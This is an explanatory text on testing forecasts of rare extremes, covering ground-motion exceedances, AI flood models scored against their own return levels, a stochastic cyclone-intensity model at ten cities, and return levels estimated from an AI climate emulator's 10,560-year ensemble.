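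A count of exceedances cannot test a forecast without an expected number to compare it with. Calderon and Baker (2026), in *Observed ground motions that exceeded design response spectra*, found that 42 of 15,111 recordings from the western United States exceeded the 2,475-year level. They present this as evidence that shaking this strong is physically possible, not as a test of how often it occurs. They also counted a recording if it exceeded the level at any of up to 105 vibration periods, from fast to slow shaking. The 2,475-year return period applies to each vibration period separately, so an exceedance at any one of them should happen more often than once in 2,475 years on average.

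### Floods measured on the model's own scale

A river model that always underestimates flood peaks will rarely exceed a threshold taken from gauge measurements. Forecasters often avoid this problem by running the model over past decades and calculating return levels from its output. If a river's measured 5-year flow is 300 m³/s and the model's is 200 m³/s, a forecast of 210 m³/s counts as a 5-year flood.

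Setting the threshold from a model's own flows is useful for warnings because a biased model may still show when a flow is unusually high. But it hides the bias. Over the period used to set the threshold, any model exceeds its own 5-year level about once in five years, however wrong its flows are. An occurrence ratio near 1 over that period is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with an AI river model at 2,003 gauging stations between 2021 and 2024. In the first, they compared the model's flows with its own return levels and the measured flows with return levels from the gauges. In the second, they compared both sets of flows with the gauge return levels. They counted a warning as correct only if the flood came on the exact day forecast.

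| Return period | False alarms, model's own levels | False alarms, gauge levels | Hit rate, model's own levels | Hit rate, gauge levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 15% | 58% | 39% | 50% |
| 5 years | 14% | 63% | 14% | 35% |
| 10 years | 0% | 71% | 0% | 25% |
| 20 years | 0% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

False alarms are given as a share of all warnings. For 5-year floods, this share rises from 14% to 63% when the threshold comes from the gauges. The 0% for rarer floods is not evidence of skill, because the hit rate is also 0% and a model that never gave a warning would also have no false alarms.

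Taccari and colleagues explain that a model whose flows are too high also has high return levels, which suppresses false alarms. But they report that the model's 10- and 20-year return levels average about 90% of the measured ones, so its peaks are usually too low. Both findings could be true if a minority of rivers with flows far too high produce most of the false alarms, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

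In January 2024, the river at Straimont, Belgium, peaked at about 57 m³/s, which was roughly a 5-year flood according to the gauge record but at least a 20-year flood on the model's scale. Taccari and colleagues consider the model's own levels right for issuing warnings. That seems reasonable if forecasters never treat the predicted flow as a physical estimate, but an engineer designing a flood wall needs the actual flow.

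Similar problems arise when the "observed" flows come from another model. In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested their AI river forecasts against both gauges and a European reconstruction of past flows. The reconstruction covers far more places, but the forecasts could agree with it partly because both contain the same errors.

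### Cyclone winds at ten cities

Tropical cyclones strike any one city so rarely that researchers simulate thousands of years of storms to estimate return periods. Gee and Ravela (2026), in *Learning a Stochastic Differential Equation Model of Tropical Cyclone Intensification*, used storms from 2016 to 2020 to find an equation, with a random term, for how a storm's wind speed changes with its surroundings. They tested it on storms from 1979 to 2015. They simulated wind speed 100 times along each real storm track and counted the combined results as 3,600 years of storms.

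They then compared observed and simulated return periods of winds within 150 km of ten cities. The two agreed for Shanghai, Kingston, Miami, Boston, Dhaka and Chittagong. In Tokyo, winds below 35 m/s were too rare in the simulations. In Hong Kong, Manila and Taipei, the return periods disagreed for winds above 45 m/s. The study contradicts itself on the direction of this error, but the simulated winds were probably too frequent, because the random term grows with wind speed and made the strongest storms too strong overall.

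The observed return periods are very uncertain. The usual formula gives the strongest wind in a 36-year record a return period of about 37 years, but the true value could be anywhere from about 10 to 1,400 years (a 95% interval). Agreement or disagreement over the strongest storms at one city is therefore only weak evidence for or against a model. The errors at Hong Kong, Manila and Taipei are more convincing because the model also made the strongest storms too strong across the Northern Hemisphere.

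The simulated record is also less varied than 3,600 years of real storms would be. Every simulated storm follows a real track from the same 36 years, so if the worst storms happened to miss a city in those years, they also miss it in the simulations.

### 10,560 years of emulated weather

An AI climate emulator can create new storms as well as new wind speeds. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) used ACE2, an emulator trained on ERA5, to generate 10,560 years of weather for the United States. The runs began from 12 starting states, and each repeated the sea temperatures and other external conditions of 2001–2022 40 times. They describe the long-run climate, whereas the 7,424-member forecast ensemble shows what could follow from a particular day.

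Paciorek and Cooley aimed to estimate levels with a yearly exceedance chance of 1 in 10,000 or less, which designers of dams and nuclear plants may need. They fitted extreme value distributions to the emulated data and compared the results with direct counts of how often the emulator exceeded each level. For rain, fitting the 499 wettest days at each place reproduced the 1,000- and 10,000-year levels well. Fitting the wettest day of each year, the most common method, gave levels that were much too high, especially in the wettest places. Both methods worked for temperature.

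The likely reason is that the wettest day in an ordinary year is not very extreme, so a curve fitted to such days can have the wrong tail. When fitted to the highest 499 days, the curve had an upper limit at 56% of places, while earlier studies of rain generally found heavy tails. Those studies may have had to include too many ordinary wet days because their records were short. But Paciorek and Cooley note that the emulator's rain could also have a lighter tail than real rain.

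The statistical uncertainty was small. For rain, the standard error was generally below 15% of the estimated level, even for most million-year levels, and for temperature it was almost always below 5%. These figures apply only to the emulator's climate. Using them for real dams requires assuming that the emulator closely resembles real weather. Paciorek and Cooley call this assumption "critical" but did not set out to test it.

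The assumption has limited support. In short simulations, the highest daily rainfall and temperature at each place were similar to those in 83 years of ERA5, and longer simulations produced higher values. The emulator can therefore produce values outside its training data, but this doesn't show that they occur at the right rate. A stricter check would count how often ERA5 exceeded the emulated 1,000-year level. If that level is right, about 8% of places should have had an exceedance in 83 years. This check would not be fully independent, because the emulator was trained on most of those years.

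### When the long-run frequency changes

All these checks become harder to interpret if the true probability changes during the record. Suppose the chance of exceeding a flood level rises steadily from 1% to 2% a year over 50 years. A single site then has a 47% chance of no exceedance, compared with 61% if the annual chance stays at 1%, so the change would be hard to detect from one site's record.

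With many sites, averaging over the whole record can hide the change. A model fitted to the whole period would give a constant chance of 1.5% and an overall occurrence ratio of 1, but the ratio would be 0.67 at the start of the record and 1.33 at the end. The model would pass the check over the past 50 years and still underestimate the chance of a flood next year.

A small shift in a distribution changes the probabilities of rare levels proportionally more than those of common ones. If a city's highest temperature of the year follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a warming of 1 °C turns the 100-year level into a 21-year level. A longer record reduces the sampling error but includes more years from the earlier, cooler climate.

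One solution is to let the probability vary with time or with a measure of global warming. The expected number of exceedances is then the sum of the yearly probabilities, and the occurrence ratio can be used as before. The ratio is best calculated separately for early and late years because errors in the trend can cancel over the whole record, although this leaves fewer events in each part.

Paciorek and Cooley assumed a stable climate, partly because their runs repeated only 22 years of conditions. They suggest running emulators under several climate scenarios in future studies, but an emulator trained on past weather may not work in a warmer world. Emulators can also learn from physics-based simulations of the future climate, but their exceedance probabilities then depend on whether those simulations are right.
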